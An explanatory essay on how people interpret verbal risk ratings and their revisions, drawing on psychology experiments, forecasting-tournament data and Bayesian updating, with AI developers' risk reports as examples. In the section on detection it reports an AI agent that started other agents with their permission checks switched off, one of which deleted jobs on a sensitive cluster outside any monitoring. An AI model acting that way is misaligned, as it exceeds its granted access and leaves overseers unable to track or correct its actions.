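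The response options made it almost impossible for the British analysts' figures for "remote chance" to fall in the official 1–5% band, and none did. The analysts rated how well each term fitted 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, with no option between 1% and 5%. The averages of 28% and 17% are better evidence that analysts attach higher numbers to the phrase than the scale does, although the Canadians' answers were so scattered that a few very high ones could have raised their average.

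Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases. When the context changed, the numbers the forecasters gave those phrases varied as much as anyone else's.

### Severity, direction and extremity

Three distortions recur often enough that a reader can watch for them.

People tend to read the same word as a higher number when the outcome is worse. Teigen connects this with politeness. A doctor who thinks a tumor is probably malignant may soften the news by saying it is "possibly" malignant, and patients often know this and adjust upward. They don't adjust "possibly a strained muscle", because doctors don't soften that kind of news. Similarly, readers may read a "low" risk of catastrophe as a higher number than a "low" risk of a delayed train, particularly if they think the organization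 has reasons to play down the catastrophe. But the wording of the outcome doesn't always matter. In the NATO experiment, people gave the same numbers whether the forecast was about civilians surviving or dying.

A word's direction is whether it draws attention to the event happening or to its not happening. "Unlikely" and "a small chance" could both stand for 20%, but "unlikely" makes people think of reasons why the event won't happen, while "a chance" makes them think of reasons why it might. Teigen describes an experiment about Marianne, a patient considering a new treatment for migraine. When people read that there was "some possibility" the treatment would help, nearly all of them advised her to try it. When they read that this was "quite uncertain", only a third did, although other people had judged both phrases to mean about 30–35%. Among participants who saw a number, 58% recommended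 the treatment.

In Anthropic's phrase "very low but not negligible," "very low" reassures readers and "not negligible" draws their attention to the possibility of harm. If a later report kept only one half of the phrase, many readers would see a change in the risk, whether or not the company meant one.

Direction also affects how people combine several opinions. According to Teigen, when two financial analysts both call a profit "rather likely", listeners conclude that it is "quite likely". When both say that a rise is "not completely certain", listeners conclude that the chance is lower than either analyst thinks. A reader could make a similar mistake when five news stories repeat a rating that comes from one judgment.

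The extremity effect is people's tendency to match words like "possible" and "improbable" to extreme values when an outcome can take a range of values, such as the depth of a flood. In one experiment that Teigen reviews, people learned that a batch of batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They chose 3.5 hours as the "possible" duration, even when as few as 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long. For "unlikely" or "improbable", people usually choose a value that nobody has seen yet. If forecasters expect the sea to rise by 50 to 90 centimeters, people give one meter as an example of an improbable rise. The chance of that is close to zero, but similar people say "improbable" means 15–30% when researchers ask for a number directly.

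When an agency writes that a flood deeper than one meter is "unlikely", it may mean a chance of one in five, while the resident thinks a flood that deep can't happen. Giving people a graph or a numerical definition doesn't reliably prevent this misunderstanding. Teigen passes on a suggestion to put the number before the word.

Readers assign a higher number to a verbal rating when the outcome is more severe and a lower number when it is more extreme. Both effects can apply to a rating of a rare catastrophe, and the experiments don't show which would be stronger.

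### Forecasts that have moved once

People who see a forecast become more certain expect it to become more certain still. Hohle and Teigen (2018) call this the trend effect in *When probabilities change*. Five earlier experiments had shown that a single revision is enough to produce it.

In one experiment, 62 students at the University of Oslo read about a fictional climate scientist who had issued forecasts in 2000 and 2013. Half the students read that her figures had risen and half that they had fallen, but all saw the same figure for 2013. The students then guessed what she would conclude ten years later. In another experiment, researchers asked students in Lillehammer, Norway, about the chance that grain yields in 2100 would reach a certain level.

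| Forecast | Earlier | Latest | Average guess for the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level rise by 2100 | 20 cm | 40 cm | 50 cm |
| Sea level rise by 2100 | 60 cm | 40 cm | 37 cm |
| Chance of about 3°C of warming | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| Chance of about 3°C of warming | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Chance of the grain yield | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| Chance of the grain yield | 70% | 60% | 48% |

Only 16% of the Oslo students and 13% of the Lillehammer students kept the latest figure as their guess. Keeping it is usually sensible, because a forecaster who already expects to raise the figure should have raised it at once.

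Perhaps the students expected the trend to continue because they thought human experts change their minds too slowly. The researchers checked this with 243 Americans, telling half that the forecasts came from a scientist and half that they came from a computer model. In the scientist group, 73% of people guessed that the trend would continue, compared with 68% in the computer group, a difference small enough to be chance. So distrust of cautious experts isn't the main explanation. More likely, people treat a change in a forecast as a change in the thing itself. Expecting a further rise would be reasonable if the sea had risen from 20 to 40 centimeters, but a scientist can raise her estimate by the same amount because she found a better model.

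The artificial setting may have strengthened the effect. People in an experiment tend to assume that every number they see is there for a reason, and an old forecast is an obvious one to use. But participants could have used it by averaging the two figures, and few did.

The experiment closest to a published risk rating used colors. In it, 78 Norwegian students were told that geologists rate landslide risk green for low, yellow for moderate and red for high. Three mountains were now yellow, but two weeks earlier one had been green, one yellow and one red. Asked who would be most worried, 61% chose the people living below the mountain that had been green, and 28% chose those below the mountain that had been red. Four students commented that there should be no difference, although they had to rank the mountains.

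Yet the students split almost evenly on whether a landslide would surprise them more on the mountain that had been rated green or the one that had been rated red. They expected the upgrade to frighten other people, but it didn't make them think a landslide there was more likely.

A final experiment tested whether concern depended more on the direction of a change or on the level of risk. An earthquake institute had raised its risk score for one city from 20% to 35%, left another at 40%, and lowered a third from 60% to 45%. Some of the 210 American participants saw all three cities, and they were less concerned about the first, which was still the safest. Among those who saw only one city, this pattern disappeared and, if anything, those shown the safest city were the most concerned. A reader who sees one revised rating with nothing to compare it with is in the same position as this second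 group.

But comparison didn't stop people from extending the trend. The most common guess, based on one revision, was that each revised score would move another 15 points in the same direction, to 50% for the first city and 30% for the third. The safest city would then become the most dangerous within two weeks.

### The same number reached from above and from below

The trend effect is about what people expect next. In 2016, Sam Maglio and Evan Polman studied whether a revision changes how people perceive the current number. The University of Toronto's *What's the likelihood of THAT happening?* gives the example of a 30% chance of rain, which can follow a forecast of 20% or 40%. People felt that the event was likelier when the figure had risen to 30% than when it had fallen to 30%.

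Pacific Standard's *How Changing Predictions Affect Our Decision-Making* reports that the result held for topics from climate change to alien life to pillows that improve sleep. In Chicago sports bars, the researchers revised the Blackhawks' chance of winning ice hockey's Stanley Cup, which affected how much liquor bartenders expected to sell. At a farmers' market, they slightly raised the stated chance that an expensive wine was defective, and shoppers chose a much cheaper, lower-quality wine. The wine result matters most for risk ratings because people changed what they did.

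In an older experiment with a similar result, participants read about a criminal suspect whose probability of guilt a profiler had revised to 60%. They were more convinced of the suspect's guilt when the profiler had raised the figure from 40% than when the profiler had lowered it from 80%.

There is also evidence against the effect. In *What are the Odds?*, a master's thesis from Vienna, Vrablicz (2021) gave 106 people four imaginary situations, such as a camping trip that depended on the weather. The chance was always 95%, but it had risen from 90% for some people and fallen from 100% for others. The events felt equally close to both groups, with average ratings of 3.18 and 3.19. The question seems able to detect differences in likelihood, because in a companion experiment people rated likely events as much closer than unlikely ones. But the study was small, most participants were students,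 and the revisions were small and near the top of the scale, so it is little more than a reason to doubt that the effect holds everywhere.

A much larger project has weakened one explanation for Maglio and Polman's finding. Construal level theory holds that people think about remote or improbable events more abstractly, and Vrablicz had expected upward revisions to make people think more concretely. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory with 11,775 people, 2,936 of them in the experiment on likelihood. Whether an event was likely or unlikely had almost no effect on how abstractly people thought about it (a standardized difference of 0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as small). The project didn't test revisions, so Maglio and Polman's finding could still be right for some other reason.

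Writers also convey the direction of a revision, often without meaning to. Teigen reports that people usually call an estimate "probable" if it has risen from 30% to 60%, and "not certain" if it has fallen from 90% to 60%. A reader who sees only the new phrase therefore gets a hint about the old one. Phrases such as "more than" have a similar effect. If an expert says "more than" one figure and later "more than" another, people find her more consistent than if she switches to "less than", even when she has changed her estimate in both cases.

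### Where the experiments stop

The probabilities that matter for catastrophes are mostly below the range these experiments cover. The forecasts in the trend experiments ran from 20% to 80%. Wintle and colleagues' participants answered on a slider marked in whole percentages, so a person who thought "very unlikely" could mean one in 10,000 had to choose between 0 and 1%. Answers are also missing most often at that end. Mandel and Irwin found that 24% of the lowest figures for "very unlikely" were missing, against 11% for "very likely". Wintle and colleagues had counted some of the blanks as zero, assuming that people who wanted zero had left the slider where it was.

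In medical studies, people have given high numbers for words meant to describe small risks. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* pools studies that asked people for numbers, and the average for "rare" was 10%. Teigen cites a medical scale that defines a "low" risk as below 0.01%, but students and doctors thought "low" meant 5–10%, at least 500 times the scale's limit. If people read an AI developer's ratings in the same way, they would take "low" to mean a 5–10% chance of catastrophe, which would alarm almost anyone.

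None of these experiments gave people a rating of "very low", changed it to "low", and asked for a probability each time. The experiment with landslide colors comes closest, but the students ranked other people's worry and never gave a number. A direct test would be easy to run. One group could see "very low" and then "low", another "low" both times, and another "moderate" and then "low". Everyone would give a probability for each rating and guess the next rating. If the trend effect carries over from numbers to words, the first group would expect "moderate" next and the last group would expect "very low", although all three groups would see the same current rating.

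The readers were all people, mostly students and online volunteers, so the results may not carry over to an AI model that summarizes a risk report for someone else. Participants in the trend experiments also learned very little about why the forecast had changed, because the researchers kept the background vague enough to fit either a rise or a fall. Real revisions usually come with a reason. Someone who learns that a rating rose because the agency repaired a broken sensor may be less inclined to expect another rise, but these experiments didn't test that.

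## Working out how large a one-step change could be

The experiments show that readers are poor at judging by feel how far a revised rating has moved. Where an organization has published its bands, readers can do better with arithmetic. The earlier estimate lies somewhere in the old word's band and the later one somewhere in the next band, so the edges of the two bands limit how small or large the change can have been.

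### From "very unlikely" to "unlikely"

Suppose an American intelligence analyst calls a coup "very unlikely" in March and "unlikely" in June. On the official US scale, the first term covers 5–20% and the second 20–45%. Her estimate may have risen from 19% to 21%, which hardly anyone would act on, or from 5% to 45%, which might lead a government to evacuate its embassy.

Odds are a good way to measure the distance between two estimates because evidence multiplies them. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The damp patch on the river wall, for example, multiplied the odds of a hidden weakness by six, from 1 to 9 (10%) to 6 to 9 (40%). If an analyst revises a probability because of new evidence, dividing her new odds by her old odds gives the odds ratio, which measures how strong she took that evidence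 to be.

The odds grow by a factor of only 1.13 from 19% to 21%, about 3.4 from 12.5% to 32.5% (the midpoints of the two bands), and about 15.5 from 5% to 45%. For the last change, the analyst would need evidence more than twice as strong as the damp patch.

The other steps on the scale have different sizes:

| Change of term | Points between midpoints | Odds ratio between midpoints | Largest possible odds ratio |
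|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance (1–5%) to very unlikely (5–20%) | 9.5 | 4.6 | 24.8 |
| very unlikely (5–20%) to unlikely (20–45%) | 20 | 3.4 | 15.5 |
| unlikely (20–45%) to roughly even chance (45–55%) | 17.5 | 2.1 | 4.9 |

The top half of the scale mirrors the bottom half, so the first row also gives the figures for a change from "very likely" to "almost certain". The smallest possible ratio is barely above 1 in every row. The bottom step is the smallest in percentage points and the largest in odds. A rise from 3% to 12.5% is only 9.5 percentage points, but it means expecting 12 or 13 coups in 100 such cases instead of three.

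If the lower band runs down to zero, as "very low" does on England's flood scale, the odds ratio has no upper limit.

### How far the assessor usually moves at once

A reader can narrow the range by considering how much the assessor changes an estimate at a time. Suppose the analyst moves two points at a time. She can then cross 20% only from between 18% and 20%, and she lands between 20% and 22%. The natural reading is a move from about 19% to about 21%. If she moves 20 points at a time, she crosses 20% from any starting point in the lower band, going on average from 12.5% to 32.5%. So a reader who compares midpoints is assuming, perhaps without noticing, a 20-point jump.

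Good forecasters seem to be closer to the first analyst. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied a four-year tournament in which volunteers made more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while the weaker ones tended to re-enter their first judgment or to make rare, large changes. The small updaters did better partly because their first estimates were more accurate and needed less correction. The researchers also gave about half of the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training. According to their account in Scientific American, the trained group then revised in smaller, more frequent steps and was more accurate.

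Those forecasters could revise whenever they liked, but an organization that publishes once a year can't. If an assessor privately moves her estimate two points a month, up or down with equal chance, it will typically end the year about seven points from where it began. If every move is upward, it will rise 24 points. So a reader should consider how much change could have built up since the last report.

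Large moves also cross edges more often than small ones. Suppose that nine in ten of an assessor's upward revisions are two points and one in ten is 15 points, and that she is equally likely to start anywhere between 5% and 20%. Out of 150 upward revisions, 135 are small, and 18 of those cross 20%. The other 15 are large, and all of them cross. Nearly half of the new words (15 of 33) therefore come from large moves. So if an assessor usually makes small revisions but sometimes makes large ones, a small move is the better guess, but not by much.

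The guess should be larger when an organization says it changes a rating only on strong evidence. If that means evidence that at least triples the odds, an estimate of 14% would become at least 33%, so the midpoints give about the right answer. Under such a rule, the old word can also be out of date. For example, if weaker evidence had doubled the odds from 19%, the estimate would already be 32%, but the published word would still be "very unlikely".

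Credit-rating agencies appear to delay changing a rating and then adjust it only partway. Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability, rating timeliness*, built a model that predicted Standard & Poor's ratings from companies' accounts and market values, then searched for the rule that best reproduced how the agency's ratings moved. Under the best-fitting rule, the agency waits until a company's credit quality is 1.8 notches (steps on the scale) away from its rating, then closes only 70% of the gap for a downgrade or 60% for an upgrade.

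For a company that has just reached the threshold, a 70% adjustment is about 1.3 notches, which leaves half a notch for later. A one-notch downgrade therefore suggests an underlying fall of nearly two notches, part of which is not yet in the rating. Agencies don't disclose their rule, so these figures come from a simulation. But if they are right, the trend effect that misled the Norwegian students, who expected a forecast that had risen to rise again, would be sensible for credit ratings.

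There is also reason to expect small moves even from cautious organizations. In *Sawtooth/Sharktooth Ratings*, Mainelli (2026) argues that letter grades invite negotiation, which leaves many borrowers just above a boundary, where a mild shock is enough to cause a downgrade. He relies on a classroom grading analogy and simulated distributions, which explain how this bunching would work but not how common it is. An assessor who would rather publish the milder word might similarly settle on 19% after a long discussion of whether the figure should be 21%.

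### Large moves that leave the word unchanged

The estimate can also change a lot while the word stays the same. If the analyst's estimate of a coup rises from 6% to 19%, both reports would still call the coup "very unlikely", but the odds grow by a factor of 3.7. That is a larger factor than the one between the midpoints of "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Similarly, both reports could say "unlikely" when the estimate rises from 21% to 44%.

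Careful forecasters are especially likely to cause this problem, because their small changes add up within a band. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a coup at 7% in January and adds two points every month. She reaches 19% in July and 21% in August, and her verbal rating changes only in August. A newspaper would then report one revision, although August's evidence was the weakest of the series. It multiplied the odds by 1.13, compared with 1.31 in February.

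ODNI tells American analysts to state how their major judgments agree with or differ from earlier published analysis, and to note any changes in judgment in recurring reports. Its directive doesn't specify whether a move within a band counts as a change. An analyst who wants readers to know about such a move can add a few words, as Anthropic did when it called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low" but higher than for earlier models.

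### When the organization publishes no numbers

When a scale's bands are not published, a reader can only try plausible step sizes, using published scales as a rough guide. The boundaries on the UK's risk register and England's flood scale rise by factors of about 3 to 10, and the odds on the American scale rise by a factor of 2 to 5 from one midpoint to the next. A factor of 2 is therefore a small step, 3 an ordinary one and 10 a large one.

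The next table applies those factors to the odds for a change from "very low" to "low". For probabilities this small, multiplying the odds is almost the same as multiplying the probability, and the difference shows only in the bottom rows.

| If "very low" meant | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 9.2% |
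| 5% | 9.5% | 13.6% | 34.5% |

The size of the change depends much more on the starting point than on the factor. The top and bottom rows are hundreds of times apart, while the left and right columns differ by about five times at most. Whether "very low" meant one in 10,000 or one in 100 therefore matters more than whether the risk doubled or tripled.

Whether either question matters depends on the decision. Suppose a backup system would cost a hospital $25,000 a year and prevent a $10 million loss. If the hospital cares only about average cost, it should buy the system when the yearly chance of the loss is above 0.25%.

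- If "very low" meant 0.01%, the hospital shouldn't buy the system, even if the risk has grown tenfold.
- If it meant 1% or 5%, the hospital should have bought the system before the revision.
- If it meant 0.1%, a doubling isn't enough to justify buying, but a tripling is.

So the size of the step matters to the hospital in only one row of the table. If the system cost $1 million a year, the break-even point would be 10%, and the size of the step would matter only in the bottom row.

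Some decisions have no single break-even point. An insurer that sets premiums in proportion to risk has to charge five times as much after a tenfold rise as after a doubling, so the premium is different for each column.

The factor also has to apply to whatever quantity the word rates. Anthropic's ratings measure expected harm, so a threefold step could mean that the harm is three times as likely, three times as severe, or some combination of the two. A reader who wants to infer a change in probability has to assume that the severity stayed the same.

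### What rounding into bands costs

In 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a force of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They then told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he thought the odds were favorable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, then measure how much information forecasters lose when a broad category replaces a number.

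The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, in the same forecasting project that Atanasov and colleagues studied. Forecasters had entered numbers, about three-quarters of them multiples of five. The researchers replaced each number with the midpoint of its band, as if a reader had seen only the word for that band, and measured how much accuracy fell.

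Their measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The table gives the mean and then the median increase in the score across questions after rounding.

| Forecasters | Seven bands of the US scale | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands | Two equal bands |
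|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7%, 0.9% | 1.9%, 1.2% | 11.8%, 7.3% | 31.4%, 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5%, 0.6% | 0.5%, 0.2% | 5.9%, 3.6% | 15.0%, 9.9% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8%, 0.9% | 3.3%, 2.4% | 17.8%, 11.0% | 48.6%, 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1%, 1.7% | 40.4%, 10.2% | 236.1%, 54.7% | 562.0%, 141.7% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their largest means look absurdly high because their original errors were tiny. If a forecaster gives 1% to something that doesn't happen, she scores 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, which is 625 times as large. The medians are a better guide to what usually happened.

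Most forecasters lost less than 1% of their accuracy with the American scale. Superforecasters lost less with it than with seven equal bands, because its bands are narrow at both ends, where they had the most accuracy to lose. The serious losses came with scales of two or three bands. Many risk ratings are closer to these scales, since an organization may have five words and use only the lowest two or three.

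These losses are for single forecasts, and rounding distorts changes more. If a reader takes each word to mean its midpoint, an estimate of 19% looks like 12.5% and one of 21% looks like 32.5%. Each error is moderate, but one is too low and the other too high, so a two-point change looks like a 20-point change.

Most assessors may be less skilled than people who enter forecasting tournaments for fun, but Friedman and colleagues found that even untrained people working alone lost accuracy when the bands were coarse. They also estimated how many equal bands each person could use before finer ones stopped making a detectable difference. Education, numeracy and thinking style barely predicted this number after adjusting for overall accuracy. The number tended to be higher for people who had an hour of training, worked in a team or answered more questions. The project assigned training and teams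 at random, so their effects are probably causal, and professional analysts usually get far more training and teamwork.

Other figures in the study support the objection. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bands, but in the simplest version of the analysis, the figure for a man of average age and accuracy who wasn't a superforecaster was about 3.6. The gap is partly due to sample size, since a small loss is hard to detect when a person makes few forecasts. Rounding also slightly improved the typical result for forecasters as a whole on estimates below 15% or above 85%, probably because too many of their near-certain forecasts were wrong. With a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. For superforecasters, rounding in the same range caused a median loss of 32%. In remarks reported by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said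 that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, but in these data that was true of the best forecasters and not of everyone. An organization that wants to split "very low" into finer grades should first have some evidence that its assessors can tell them apart.

Some practitioners object that customers don't need the detail. A writer in The Cipher Brief, who has sat through debates over whether something was "likely" or "very likely", thinks "likely" would have been enough. That is true whenever the customer would do the same thing at 60% and at 90%, just as the hospital would at 0.02% and at 0.1%. Friedman and colleagues accept that a few points often make no difference to a single decision, but argue that officials make a great many decisions, a few points will change some of them, and nobody knows beforehand which ones.

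The tournament can't show how finely anyone can grade the risk of a catastrophe. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and the project could score every answer. An assessor who claims to distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.3% risk would need an enormous record to show this. If 1,000 independent events each had a 0.3% chance, there would be about a one in five chance that no more than one of them would happen. One is also the expected number if each event had a 0.1% chance.

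## Finding out why a rating changed and how far each reason should move you

The bands limit how far a rating can have moved, but they don't show which of the six reasons caused the change. Finding the reason often helps more than studying the bands, because some reasons should change a reader's view of the risk a lot and others not at all.

### An incident

When an incident prompts a revision, the notice usually names the incident, gives a date, and covers the same system as the previous rating. How far the estimate should move depends on how much the assessor already knew.

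Suppose a factory inspector thinks a certain kind of gas leak happens 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and then one happens. The usual model treats leaks as a Poisson process, meaning they occur independently at a steady rate that nobody knows exactly. A gamma distribution describes what the inspector believes about that rate. Its two parameters, shape and rate, work like a number of past leaks and a number of years of watching. Shape divided by the rate parameter gives the average estimate. To update, the inspector adds new leaks to the shape and new years to the rate parameter.

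- With a weak prior (shape 0.5, rate 5), one leak in one year raises the estimate from 0.1 to 1.5/6, or 0.25 leaks a year.
- With a firm prior (shape 5, rate 50), the same leak raises it from 0.1 to 6/51, or about 0.12.

The weak prior is a standard one. Atwood (1994) derived it in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, for analysts who have a rough idea of the average and know little else. It is equivalent to having seen half a failure in a time of 1/(2 × the average), which is five years here. If the inspector ignored the rough average, one leak in a year would give an estimate of 1.5 leaks a year.

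An incident is often only a step toward the event the rating covers. If one leak in 200 ends in an explosion, then under the weak prior a leak raises the estimated yearly chance of an explosion from 0.05% to about 0.125%. If the factory contained this leak easily, the one-in-200 estimate should fall a little.

The 2011 Fukushima accident shows how much the treatment of the old record matters. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, used four models to estimate the rate of reactor core meltdowns with and without that accident. They counted ten meltdowns in about 15,000 reactor-years, treating Fukushima's three reactors as one accident.

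| How the model treats the past | Meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reactor-year counts equally | 6.2 | 6.7 | up 8% |
| The same, combined with an engineering estimate | 4.1 | 4.4 | up 8% |
| Safety improves steadily over time | 0.10 | 0.32 | 3.3 times |
| Recent years count for more | 0.44 | 19.5 | 44 times |

When every year since the 1950s counts equally, a tenth meltdown barely changes the average. The model that favors recent years multiplies the weight of earlier accidents by about 0.81 each year, so an accident from ten years ago keeps only about an eighth of its weight. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque think a very large increase is realistic, because tsunamis of that height were already on record in the area and the operator and regulator had ignored them. But their abstract gives a tenfold increase, while the model's figures imply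 44-fold, so the exact size is not very reliable.

Incident counts also need to be compared with usage. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis by the AI insurer AIUC, recorded incidents with the most advanced AI systems grew by about 100% a year from 2023 to 2025, while usage grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the period. When any one data series was left out, the 2025 rate was between 11% and 31% of the 2023 rate. As an insurer, AIUC has some interest in this result, and the recorded rate would also fall if a growing share of incidents went unreported.

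If the factory now handles 4.5 times as much gas as when the inspector formed her weak prior, this year counts as 4.5 of the old years. One leak then gives an estimate of 1.5/9.5, or about 0.16 leaks per old year, which is 0.71 leaks per calendar year at the new volume. The growth in use should already have raised the estimate to 0.45 before anything leaked, so it accounts for most of the increase.

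### What an incident shows about detection

How people discovered an incident also matters. If monitoring caught it at once, the earlier years with no reported incidents probably had none, but if it came to light by accident, there may have been others that nobody noticed.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, describes an incident at Anthropic. An AI agent working for an employee started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. The company's automated monitoring covered none of these agents, and people discovered the deletion because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

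Suppose the inspector with the firm prior learns from a leak that her sensors have always caught only one leak in five. Her six recorded leaks in 51 years now imply about 30 actual leaks, so her estimate is 0.59 leaks a year instead of 0.12. The leak itself added less than 0.02 to her estimate, and the discovery about the sensors added nearly 0.5.

In another case, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after security incidents involving its models. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Greg Casar of Texas asked which models and what period the runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three known incidents were the only ones. Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000, but that rate is useful only if the review would have found most of any other incidents.

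The opposite mistake is also possible. If the factory replaces sensors that caught one leak in five with sensors that catch them all, recorded leaks will rise about fivefold even if the pipes leak no more than before.

### A new model under an old name

In a model-driven revision, the list of covered systems or the name of the main model has changed. The old evidence is about a different model or set of systems, so it should count for less.

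One way to give past evidence less weight is to multiply both parameters of the gamma distribution by the same fraction. The average stays the same but rests on less evidence. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's fourth model does this to the nuclear record every year. Halving both parameters of the inspector's weak prior gives a shape of 0.25 and a rate of 2.5. One leak in the following year then raises the average to 1.25/3.5, or about 0.36 leaks a year.

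| Prior | Estimate before | After a year with one incident | After a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm (5, 50) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.098 |
| Weak (0.5, 5) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| Weak, halved for a new object (0.25, 2.5) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.071 |

Discounting leaves the estimate unchanged but makes the next piece of evidence, good or bad, count for more. The estimate also depends on which model had the incident. If the old model had it and the developer then replaced that model, the estimate goes to 0.25 and stays there after the discount, with less evidence behind it. Only an incident in the new model gives 0.36.

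Halving is arbitrary, and a better-founded discount depends on how different the two objects are. Reznik (2026) derived a formula for the best fraction of the old evidence to count in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*. Any difference between the objects limits how much the old evidence should count, however much of it there is. Suppose the old model failed in 1% of tasks and the new one fails in 2%. Under his formula, 10,000 tasks with the old model count as about 158 tasks with the new one, and a million count as only about 160. Nobody knows the new failure rate in advance, but Reznik shows that a rough guess at the difference is good enough. He also finds that using a large, mismatched record at full weight is far worse than ignoring it.

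Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that the old system's record can be too optimistic a starting point for assessing the new one, even when the new one is certainly no worse. This matters because developers may argue that a new model is at least as safe as the old one, and that the old record is therefore a cautious starting point.

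Suppose the old system was equally likely to be flawless or to fail in 10% of tasks, while the new one is equally likely to be flawless or to fail in 1%. The new one is safer on average. Now suppose it passes 50 tests. A rater who starts from the old system's odds reasons that a 10% failure rate would almost certainly have shown up, so she estimates the expected failure rate at about 0.05%. But a system that fails in 1% of tasks has about a 60% chance of passing all 50 tests, so passing them is only weak evidence that the new system is flawless. The correct estimate is about 0.38%, roughly seven times hers.

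Doubt about whether the new system is no worse can matter even more. If the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 tasks and the rater is 95% sure that the new one is no worse, then by Littlewood and colleagues' formula the expected failure rate before any testing could be as high as 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% chance that the new system is worse. They use this example to show how extreme a worst-case assumption can be.

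### Greater uncertainty

Sometimes a notice reports less confidence or a wider range without a new event or model. Expected harm can then rise even if the assessor's best guess is the same as last year.

People who assess rare events are usually unsure by a factor ("maybe ten times more, maybe ten times less") rather than by a few percentage points. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, describes this kind of doubt. The truth is equally likely to be above or below the median, and sigma (σ) measures the spread. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2).

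Suppose the median probability of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. With a sigma of 1, about two-thirds of the distribution lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and the mean is 1.6 in 10,000. With a sigma of 2, about two-thirds lies within a factor of 7.4, and the mean is 7.4 in 10,000. If the disaster would kill a million people, expected deaths rise from about 165 to about 739, although the median hasn't changed. The mean rises because the high end of the range can go up by several in 10,000, while the low end can't fall by more than 1 in 10,000.

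Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) make a related argument about severity in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*. They show that more uncertainty about warming means more expected damage if each extra degree does more harm than the one before. If damage grows with the square of warming, a guaranteed 3°C causes 9 units of damage, while an even chance of 2°C or 4°C causes 10 on average. They were answering people who cite uncertainty as a reason not to cut emissions.

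There are serious objections to treating uncertainty as risk. The mean depends heavily on the far end of the distribution, which nobody has observed. With a sigma of 3, the mean in the example would be 90 in 10,000, or nearly 1%, so an assessor could justify almost any rating by choosing how much uncertainty to admit. An honest assessor's ratings would also look more alarming than an overconfident one's. The median may also change as uncertainty grows. If an assessor loses faith in an alarming test, she may fall back on a low base rate, and her estimate of the risk should then go down.

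But leaving out the far end isn't neutral, because it treats the worst possibilities as having no probability. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has plants add the mean risks from different hazards, and its guide calls it essential to recognize the uncertainties. Medians don't add up this way. Ten hazards like the one above, each with a sigma of 2, have a combined mean of 74 in 10,000, although their medians sum to only 10 in 10,000.

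The reply seems right for anyone deciding what to spend on protection, but the objection still limits what an assessor can claim. She should be able to say what made her less sure, such as a test that stopped distinguishing between models, and what evidence would make her surer. A reader should then raise their estimate of the expected harm without concluding that the world has become more dangerous. Better evidence is also worth more than before because it can remove more doubt.

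### Safeguards, new scales and corrections

When the notice gives a changed safeguard as the reason, last year's rating was still right for last year, but the current estimate should reflect the new level of protection. Estimates for later years depend on how long the change lasts. Suppose a plant has a 0.1% yearly chance of a serious accident with its backup cooling and a 2.4% chance without it. If the backup is out for one month, the chance for that year is about 0.29%, nearly three times the usual figure, and the next year it returns to 0.1%. A reader who carried the raised rating forward would overestimate the risk once the backup was working again.

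In a scale change, the definitions, a threshold or the wording changes but the evidence does not. A scale change should therefore affect how you translate the words into numbers, but not your beliefs about past, present or future risk. The assessor can make the translation easy by rating the current evidence once on both the old and new scales.

Wording can change only to clarify scope. In April 2026, three days after publishing its risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic edited two sections to make clear that they covered risks from failures like those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. Anyone who had quoted the earlier version might have thought the company had changed its mind.

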